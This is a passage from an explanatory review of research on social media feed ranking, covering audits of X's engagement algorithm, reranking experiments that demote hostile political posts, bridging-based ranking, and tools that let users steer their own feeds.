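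Kim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, so they did not label any posts "divisive" or "low-quality" or ask people directly whether they wanted such content. They used fictional readers so that participants would not feel judged on their own habits, though they concede that the answers may therefore reflect less closely how people think about their own feeds. They also accept that it may be impossible to establish a person's "true" preferences, but argue that answers given with time to reflect approximate them more closely than reactions during a hurried scroll.

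That reply is partly reasonable. The limit of ten coins forced people to choose between kinds of content, whereas star ratings let them give everything five stars. But the one-minute timer and the instruction to act on instinct made people's behaviour unusually impulsive, which biased the comparison in favour of reflection. Having time to think also doesn't tell people what a feed would be like to use. Ruth could sincerely ask for only repair videos and be bored of them within a week.

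Asking people about a video they have just watched avoids some of this idealisation, because they are judging an experience instead of imagining one. It is less useful for finding out what they would like but have never been shown. A platform could first ask users what they want, then check whether they are glad to have received it. It would need to keep asking because, as one participant in the study said, people may feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

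## Independent audits and field experiments on live feeds

Researchers outside the platforms can also ask people about posts from their real feeds, and change those feeds to see how people respond. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, notes that such researchers rarely have partnerships with platforms, and that a platform's interests limit what its partners can test.

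### How outsiders test a feed

Many independent studies use a browser extension, a small program that can read or change a web page before the user sees it. The simplest kind saves a copy of the posts in someone's feed so that researchers can ask about them later. Other extensions change the feed itself. If Ruth installed one, it would work as follows:

1. She opens X in her browser, and X sends a batch of posts that it has already chosen and ranked.
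2. The extension intercepts the batch and sends it to the researchers' server.
3. A language model on the server scores each post, for example for hostility towards a political party.
4. The server returns the posts in a new order, and Ruth's browser displays them.

In one experiment on X, this added about three seconds when people first opened the feed. The method's main weakness is that researchers see only the posts X has sent. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, uses the word *inventory* for all the posts a platform would consider showing someone, and outsiders have little access to it. Researchers can easily move a post down, but they have to find any extra posts elsewhere.

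Researchers can pay people to switch between two feeds that a platform already offers, so they don't have to alter the feeds themselves. They can also build their own feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write ranking algorithms for real users.

### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). A browser extension covered each person's screen while it saved the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the person about every post.

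The table shows how the engagement-based posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
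| Reader wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Labelling the same posts with GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results, so readers' political views probably don't explain the difference.

The chronological feed shows what people would have seen based only on whom they chose to follow. Twitter's algorithm selected angrier posts than that feed did. Users' ratings are evidence against the explanation that they wanted the angriest posts and had no other way to ask for them. They wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political posts less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking keeps people on the site longer.

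The participants were not typical Twitter users. They came from a website where people do paid online tasks, and 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a national survey. They reported their feelings right after reading each post, so the audit cannot show whether those feelings lasted.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests why software that learns from people's behaviour might choose posts they say they don't want. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature, and compared their answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values correlated positively (0.30) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values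 that X's algorithm amplified.

Replies may be partly responsible. People's favourites and reposts mostly matched their values, but the correlation between replies and values was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and X's formula has given replies far more weight than favourites. The evidence for this explanation is thin, however, because only about 65 of the 961 recorded actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that confirming the mechanism would require an experiment.

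### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if a feed followed people's stated preferences. They scored each post 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. From the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, they kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

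Posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in Twitter's, and fewer of them were partisan or hostile. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. The feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other, so a left-wing user who asked for a more pleasant feed would see fewer attacks on the left but not on the right. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

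Posts from the other side had made up 16% of the political posts people saw under engagement ranking, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore isolate people politically more than ranking by engagement. The young adults who built ideal news feeds kept a more balanced mix, but they chose from posts that researchers had balanced in advance. Research on Facebook that Milli and colleagues discuss found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, but favour their own party on reflection as well.

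The result may also depend on the small pool of twenty posts, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. People might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if the pool had contained more.

A small change to the method, breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts, avoided the problem. Suppose Ruth wants six of her twenty posts, is indifferent to eight and rejects six. The six she wants come first in her feed, and four of the eight fill the remaining places. If the software chooses the four least hostile, Ruth loses nothing by her own account. When Milli and colleagues broke ties this way, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more posts from their own side.

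This tie-break is a simple case of ranking by a *societal objective function*, which scores a post by its likely effect on society, such as on support for democracy, regardless of whether it appeals to the viewer. A platform could add such a score to its ranking formula. Researchers have to alter feeds while people are using them to find out whether this changes people's attitudes.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

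Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this for 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model gave each political post one point for each of these eight things it expressed:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
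- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep the other side at a distance
- biased judgements of politically disputed facts

A post with at least four points counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

For three days, the extension left every participant's feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, so they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The researchers took the extra posts from other participants' feeds.

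Participants rated their feelings towards the other party before and after the experiment, from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible values from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which makes it less likely that either result was due to chance. Most participants also said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

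When people saw fewer hostile posts, they also reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, in answer to short questions inside the feed. This effect was gone by the survey at the end of the experiment, so there is clearer evidence that the ranking changed how people felt while scrolling than that it changed how they felt in general.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts in their 2024 account. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the version in *Science* found people spent less time on the less hostile feeds. A platform could not safely assume that making its feed less hostile would leave time spent unchanged.

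### Bridging-based ranking and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*Bridging-based ranking* tries to find better posts, rather than only demote hostile ones, by favouring items that appeal to people on different sides of a divide. Suppose that, among equal numbers of cyclists and drivers, 90% of cyclists and 10% of drivers would like a post mocking drivers, while 45% of each group would like a post about repairing a dangerous junction. The mocking post would get more likes overall, at 50% compared with 45%. A bridging rule might instead rank posts by their approval in the less enthusiastic group, which would put the junction post first, at 45% compared with 10%.

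In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this idea along with other redesigns. Their extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Of the 9,386 participants, a control group kept their ordinary feeds, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of five rankings. The table shows each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarization, which combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other side.

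| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as liberals holding typically conservative views | Not significant |
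| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and average Democrats both to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but the differences between the rankings were too uncertain to show which works best. The experiment therefore does not prove that adding news reduces polarization more than showing people posts that both parties like.

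The researchers had planned to combine the five groups, which together were 0.027 standard deviations less polarized than the control group. This effect is very small; if the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with a new ranking would be less polarized than about 51% of the control group, instead of 50%. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth.

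They also compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggest that research of this kind is starting to produce replicable results. But the 2.1 degrees is extra warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 came from people feeling cooler towards their own. People may have cooled because they became less tribal, which would be an improvement, or because they became more disillusioned with politics. A small rise in general trust in other people supports the first explanation.

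Responses also fell from 5,700 in the survey before the election to 3,739 in the January survey, so the estimates come from only part of the sample. The researchers found no sign that the people who stopped answering differed significantly from those who continued.

### What the new rankings cost

With the new rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These figures cover desktop use only. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why X was different. They conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best for business, so a change that helps society need not reduce use.

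The new rankings also slightly worsened people's reports of their recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the fall, with effects of −0.068 and −0.064. News can be upsetting, and people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. These rankings could also crowd out posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The organisers also say they never properly tested the rankings with users.

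The ranking estimated to improve relations between the parties the most was also estimated to worsen users' experience the most. A platform that asked users only "Was this worth your time?" might have rejected it. The version that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones looks more promising, because it reduced polarization without a significant fall in reported experience.

The experiment detected no effect on well-being, empathy towards the other side or support for political violence. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

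An experiment on Bluesky suggests that a less hostile feed can be more enjoyable. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of people who post unusually often, demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive ones. After the election, the engagement-based feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological one. People with the redesigned feed saw less outrage and enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed.

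*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the study behind the announcement, found that these differences in content did not detectably change how extreme people's views on issues were. However, the engagement-based feed made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, which could matter later if they adapt to what they believe others think.

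### Meta's null results and X's two feeds

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some users chronological feeds, which did not detectably change affective polarization. They also tested showing fewer reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political advertisements. None of these three changes detectably affected polarization or the other political attitudes they measured.

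One possible reason is that these changes did not target the content most likely to cause hostility. For example, the chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested on Facebook made uncivil posts rarer but untrustworthy sources more common.

Facebook may also have affected the comparison by changing its ranking during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made emergency changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the experiment, people with the "ordinary" algorithm therefore had one that was more restrictive than usual. This criticism applies most directly to the findings about misinformation, and it doesn't show that the results for attitudes would otherwise have been different.

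Switching off a feed's algorithm may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in summer 2023, when X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. They randomly assigned 4,965 participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

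| Measure at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Disliked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

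People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on these measures and ended up close to those who had used it all along. People who switched it off hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues found that, compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts 3% more likely. It made posts from news organisations 58% less likely to appear and posts from political activists 27% more likely.

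The researchers think the effect lasts because people follow new accounts. Someone who discovers a conservative activist through the algorithm may start following the account, and its posts will then appear in their chronological feed too. After the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen about 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had kept the chronological setting. This also complicates audits such as the one at Twitter, because the chronological feed they use for comparison may already reflect years of recommendations.

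There are two reasons for caution. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in serious news. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences did not change the results, but these people may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. And the researchers inferred, rather than observed, that the algorithm's influence lasts, because no one in the experiment switched it on and then off again.

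Their explanation also fits opinions better than it fits affective polarization. Switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarization either, so there was no effect on it to persist. Meta's null result on polarization may therefore have a simpler explanation. For example, ordinary ranking and chronological feeds may not differ enough in hostile content to change how people feel about the other party within a few months.

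The results are specific to X in 2023. Its owner can change the algorithm at any time, and another platform's algorithm might favour the left or neither side.

### Short tests, desktop feeds and single users

These experiments also differ in how large an effect they could have found. Piccardi and colleagues chose people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, told them to use X only through a web browser and measured the results after a week. This was a good way to test whether hostile posts can affect people at all, but it may overstate the effect on a typical user, who sees less politics. It also doesn't show whether people would get used to the new feed.

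Stray and colleagues ran their experiment for much longer, and people usually take about three months to adjust to a ranking change, so novelty is unlikely to explain their results. Other ways of reducing polarization, such as showing people a video or arranging a conversation, have an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Researchers doubt that this effect lasts, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking running indefinitely.

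However, their extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If Ruth saw three quarters of her posts on her phone, a new ranking on her laptop would affect only the remaining quarter. This may partly explain the small average effect.

Changing one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. If a whole platform adopted a less hostile ranking, people might become slightly less hostile and share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write differently. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than they measured in their experiment.

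Creators can exploit a bridging score as they exploit other proxies. A politician could learn which compassionate phrases raise the score and add them to the same attacks. Experiments on scattered volunteers would miss such tactics.

*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of 60 studies of recommender systems and polarization, found that simulations tend to suggest greater potential for polarization, while experiments on real users tend to find effects that depend on the circumstances. Simulations can follow a feedback loop over any period, but they depend on assumptions about how strongly people react. A six-month experiment measures real reactions but misses effects that take years to appear.

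### Who chose the goals

In all of these redesigns, researchers decided what a better feed would be. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight signs of hostility from earlier research on threats to democracy. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, expert judges helped select three rankings from a competition, and the researchers added two of their own. Google Jigsaw, which provided some of the funding, had built the classifiers used in those two. Participants agreed to take part but did not choose what their feeds would promote or know which ranking they had.

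Stray and colleagues reply that they wanted to make disagreement more constructive, not to make people agree. They regard disagreement as a basic part of democracy. They also used established measures of hostility, empathy and support for violence. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of promoting one party's views, but it does not settle whether affective polarization is the right target. They acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that it leads people to support undemocratic behaviour or violence, and their own rankings reduced affective polarization without changing support for violence.

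Researchers have also tried to limit how much they interfere. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the partisan-animosity experiment, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts without removing any because removal might raise concerns about censorship. People could still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them, so for most purposes a very low position in a feed is close to removal.

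In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady defends his Bluesky feed by saying that "we’re not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". He argues that the feed only stops a few extreme users from drowning out everyone else. That describes the limit on prolific posters well, but the feed also demoted posts that software classified as toxic, which required someone to decide what counts as toxic.

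A better reply is that ordinary feeds promote values too. Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplified posts expressing conformity, tradition and security, and demoted posts expressing care for others or for nature. X's users had not chosen this either. Leaving the ranking alone therefore still favours some values over others, although this doesn't give researchers any special authority to decide which. Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual user.

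The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge now plan to offer feeds that people can choose on Bluesky. This would answer the objection about consent, but the people who choose a bridging feed may be the least hostile to begin with.

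## Studies of tools that let users steer their own feeds

How many people would choose such a feed depends partly on how many ever change a setting. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop, at most a few per cent of users used any control other than the follow button. According to research at Twitter in 2022, between one and ten per cent of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

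Meta's experience with hiding like counts suggests that these figures don't mean most people are content with what they get. According to an internal document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of people would have kept whichever setting Meta chose, perhaps because they didn't care or never noticed. The other 65% switched the counts back on, so people do change settings when they miss something. None of these percentages measures how many people are better off without like counts.

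Platforms can increase the use of controls by introducing them at sign-up, prompting people during a session or placing a button on every post. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with such methods. But if only 1% of people use a control at first, a tenfold increase would still leave 90% not using it.

### Learning from the few who object

A rarely used button can still help people who never press it, because a platform can train a model on the presses and predict when other people would press it. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. That was enough data to train the model described earlier, which predicts whether a viewer will dismiss a post. Ranking with this model also produced a 3.9% increase in a survey measure of whether posts helped people understand political issues, and a 4.3% increase in a measure of whether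 they led to useful political discussions.

Facebook also looked for accounts whose posts drew negative reactions from many different kinds of people. Using this signal improved answers to a question about quality by more than 2%. Variety matters because, as a 2019 study of Twitter found, some people report posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms therefore limit how much such signals count, or score how much they trust each user's reports.

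A dismissal is also ambiguous. If Ruth dismisses a clip of a shouting driver, she may object to the shouting, to cycling videos in general or to seeing the same clip twice. She can't use the button to explain why, or to ask for a repair video instead.

### Asking in plain language

Several Meta apps now let people say what they want to see in their feeds. Threads introduced a tool called "Dear Algo" in February 2026 and added "Your Algo" on 16 June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the topics that the software has inferred a person likes and lets them add or remove some. Facebook has a similar list, and since October its users can also type requests to a chatbot, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. These requests affect both the main feed and Reels. Facebook may also ask users why they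 marked a post "Interested" or "Not interested".

Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system behind Instagram's version, which they helped to build at Meta. For Ruth, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads a selection of her recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "angry drivers" and "bicycle restoration".
2. The software drops any interest that fewer than three of her past actions support, and Instagram shows her some of the rest.
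3. She removes "angry drivers" and adds "bicycle repair". Her edits override the model's later guesses until she changes them.
4. The software searches for repair videos, using her words and any related videos in her history.
5. It temporarily raises these videos in the ranking and can reserve a few top places for them. A running count of how many she has seen keeps them from flooding her feed.

When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% (about 5% of all those rated) were things they had viewed but weren't interested in. In these cases, the software clearly inferred the wrong interests from users' behaviour, and users could correct it. But users do not always welcome an interest that is accurate. For example, Ruth might agree that she watches angry drivers and still wish she didn't.

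Among people who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, an average of 79.6% of those interests produced at least one matching video on the day they were added. In a randomised experiment, removing all the special treatment for added interests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points, so roughly 46% would have produced a match without it. One match in a day is also a low standard. A better sign is that matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users with a declared interest.

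Removing a topic appears harder to evaluate. An improved filter reduced the same-day reappearance of removed interests by 11.8% relative to the previous filter, but this does not show how often they still come back.

People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.90% of their other recommendations. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were more likely to skip it within three seconds. This could reflect the familiar gap between what people ask for and what holds their attention. But the videos were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so Instagram may instead have picked poor videos on the right topics. Either way, a company that judged the feature by viewing time might conclude that it should show people less of what they requested.

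All these results come from people who had already declared an interest, so they do not show how many people do. In June 2026, Instagram was still looking for ways to make users aware of the feature, such as letting them pull down the home screen to reach it. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said of the planned changes that "some might not work" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). Participants in the 2024 workshop hoped that language models would make controls more attractive, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

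Outsiders also know little about how most controls work. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, found nine common types of control on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers, though the platforms differed widely. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* quotes his conclusion that there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content or how the tools alter feeds. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a more transparent design that would let users see a log of their past instructions, revise them, and adjust the strength of each one if the software had responded too strongly.

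### When people do not know what to ask for

Even a system that followed every instruction would depend on people giving good ones. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people leave out important details because they do not foresee which posts their instructions will let in. They built an interviewer, based on a language model, that asks questions to draw out those details.

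The study had 400 participants. Each first chose a kind of feed, such as sports or news, and described it in writing. Half then talked to the interviewer, which asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, they rated how much that preference mattered. The interviewer turned the conversation into a detailed specification, which they could correct. The other half were told to consider the same matters and write a second description themselves.

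One participant asked for posts about "what is happing in my community". After the interviewer asked where that was, the specification called for a calm feed of news about north-east Ohio. Another asked for sports scores and got mostly soccer until the interviewer established that they wanted the NFL, NBA, MLB and UFC.

To build each feed, a language model searched 10,000 to 20,000 posts from Bluesky. It discarded irrelevant posts, then scored the rest from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the description. Participants saw the feeds from their first and second descriptions side by side, without labels. They rated the top twenty posts in each and said which feed they preferred. The table includes an earlier study in which 102 people used a less developed version of the interviewer.

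| Study and second method | Preferred second feed | No preference | Preferred first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, interview | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Earlier study, written instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Main study, interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Main study, written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the interview feeds were better than the feeds from their first descriptions. This is puzzling because the interviews had added many preferences, and participants had approved the resulting specifications. They also approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 60% in the others.

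Popowski and colleagues think the specifications recorded what people wanted but not how much they wanted it. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn. But the interview led to a specification about learning fashion, and the participant preferred the first feed because it was more positive. A short description has an advantage here because whatever someone includes in two sentences is probably what matters most to them.

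Too many conditions can also leave too few suitable posts. If 50 of the available posts are about *Star Wars*, and a fan agrees to four further, unrelated conditions that each rule out half of the posts, only about three posts will meet them all. The software then has to fill the other seventeen places in the feed with posts that fail at least one condition. One fan in the main study complained that the interview feed contained less *Star Wars* than the feed from the first description. Others found their interview feeds repetitive, which the software could not correct because it scored each post separately.

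Before the main study, the researchers changed the interviewer's instructions to avoid needless detail and added the ratings of importance. This time people clearly preferred the interview feeds. They liked 56% of the posts in them, up from 50%, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The written instructions, which only told people what to think about, produced no significant improvement.

Some of the preference may have come from the interview itself. Interviewed participants rated posts from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. They may have become harder to please after thinking more about what they wanted. They may also have recognised the feed they had worked on for longer and favoured it. The test took a single session and compared two feeds that participants had designed themselves, so it does not show whether they would prefer either to a platform's ordinary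 feed, or still like it a month later.

### Ranking by 78 values

Users could adjust a set of sliders instead of writing instructions. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) began with 145 values from six academic lists, including psychologists' lists of basic human values and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about. They removed values that a language model could not judge from a single post, such as "diversity of content", and merged those that tended to appear together. This left 78 values, including "wisdom" and "adding humor".

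Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed. A language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each value the user has selected, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The extension then ranks the posts by a familiar kind of formula:

**score = Σ (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)**

Suppose Ruth gives "usefulness" a weight of 0.8, "cheerfulness" 0.5 and "adherence to norms" −0.3. If her friend's photograph scores 1 for usefulness and 2 for cheerfulness, its total is 1.8. If the road-tax post scores 2 for adherence to norms and 0 for the others, its total is −0.6. Ruth now chooses the weights instead of X's staff. Her chance of writing a furious reply no longer counts towards a post's total, but it still affects which 70 posts the extension receives, because X selects those.

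The model's scores were about as good as one person's judgement. They differed from the average human rating by 0.45 points, whereas individual raters differed from the average of the other raters by 0.61.

In an experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds. Some had all 78 values and others had only one of the six lists. People with the full set used almost half of it on average. They most wanted cheerful, useful and high-quality posts, and least wanted spam. But tastes varied, and 61.5% of the values were each chosen by fewer than half of the participants, so a platform that offered only the most popular values would leave many people without something they wanted.

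The weights people chose also depended on which other values were available, so whoever writes the list influences the answers. People who had only the list containing "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full set gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options replaced it with something more precise, such as tolerance or compassion. That is plausible, but it means the first group's sliders didn't show how important equality itself was to them.

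In separate interviews, ten of twelve people preferred the full set to a single list. Several were frustrated with X's existing controls, and one said that the effects of "Not Interested" soon wore off. Neither study tested whether people kept using the extension or were happier with their feeds after a few weeks.

A deeper limitation of scoring posts by the values they express is that people may not want to read about a value they hold. Someone who values knowledge will probably like knowledgeable posts, but someone who values self-restraint may not want to read about it and would be better served by a feed that is easy to close. Participants on average gave "restraint" a negative weight, which reflects the posts they want to see, not how they want to live.

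### Prompting people to choose

The best evidence that a control can have lasting effects on real feeds comes from a study of a simpler tool. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) used Facebook advertisements to recruit more than 3,000 people for a five-week experiment. They asked participants how politically slanted and how reliable they wanted their news to be, and got permission to see which news pages they followed. Most participants said they had never really chosen these pages and had relied almost entirely on suggestions from friends and Facebook's software.

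A week later, the researchers showed some participants a list of popular news pages, balanced in slant and reliability, with a button to follow or unfollow each one. Some of them also received information about the pages' slant or reliability. A control group saw no list.

Of those who saw the list without extra information, 73% changed at least one page. Across the three groups that saw the list, the average slant of people's news pages, in either direction, fell by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the difference between partisans and independents in the study.

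Reliability improved by 0.21 standard deviations, but only when people got information about it. People already had a fair idea of their own pages' slant. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the researchers' measure, compared with only 0.19 for reliability. Information without the list had no detectable effect. So people needed both to know which pages were reliable and to have an easy way to act on that knowledge.

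The pages people followed also moved closer to what they had described as ideal. This is stronger evidence than answers about an imaginary feed, because the choices affected the participants' own Facebook accounts. To check whether participants were trying to impress the researchers, Braghieri and colleagues gave up their permission to see one group's follows, let its members confirm this, and asked for the records again only at the end. Reliability still rose in that group.

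The changes lasted for at least four weeks. That may not prove that people stayed committed to their choices, since inertia had preserved the old list and would preserve the new one too. But among participants who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page through the list more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet in the next month.

As with the sliders, the options offered affected the result. People rarely added pages that were not on the list, so part of the improvement came from the researchers' decision to make it balanced. Within the list, people tended to choose pages that brought them closer to their stated ideals. A platform that offered a list of its most partisan pages could expect a different result, even with users still free to choose.

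### Effort, defaults and other people

Controls respect people's autonomy in a way predictions cannot, because people can correct the software when it misunderstands them. Controls also take effort to use. The interview study took about 40 minutes, and the researchers paid people to complete it. Surveys at Meta found that young users rarely changed their settings and that trying to change notification settings was "overwhelming". The people who would benefit most from a different feed may be the least able to set one up, particularly late at night.

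If only a few confident users adjust their feeds, everyone else keeps the platform's defaults, and the company can cite the unused settings as evidence that those users are satisfied. That inference is unsafe, given the like-count figures. Platforms therefore need to justify their defaults even where people can change them.

Responding to an occasional prompt takes less effort than finding a settings page. Braghieri and colleagues compare their list to the privacy check-ups that Facebook already sends, and suggest that governments could require something similar if platforms refuse. However, the 73% who changed their follows had answered an advertisement and agreed to take part in a study, so a smaller share of ordinary users would probably respond to a pop-up.

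Better controls could also make some problems worse. Popowski and colleagues warn that people could use custom feeds to avoid all news or see only claims that confirm a false belief. Someone could also publish a feed that collects posts by members of a vulnerable group and directs harassers to them. On Bluesky, such a feed can draw on any public post, even if its writer expected only a few dozen readers. The researchers suggest a privacy setting that keeps posts out of these feeds while leaving them visible to ordinary visitors.

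A viewer's settings change only that viewer's feed, so they cannot protect people who appear in other feeds. Even if Ruth removes angry drivers from her recommendations, a cyclist whom one of them has filmed still cannot remove the clip from everyone else's.

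## Case reports of stakeholders helping to design ranking systems

*Multi-stakeholder recommendation* means designing recommenders for everyone they affect, not just the people who use them. In *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri (2020) gives the example of a music service, which affects artists as well as listeners. If it favours songs that are already popular, it can fail both listeners with unusual tastes and little-known musicians. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) also count the people an item is about, such as a cyclist filmed in a clip, who has a stake in the feed even if she never opens the app.

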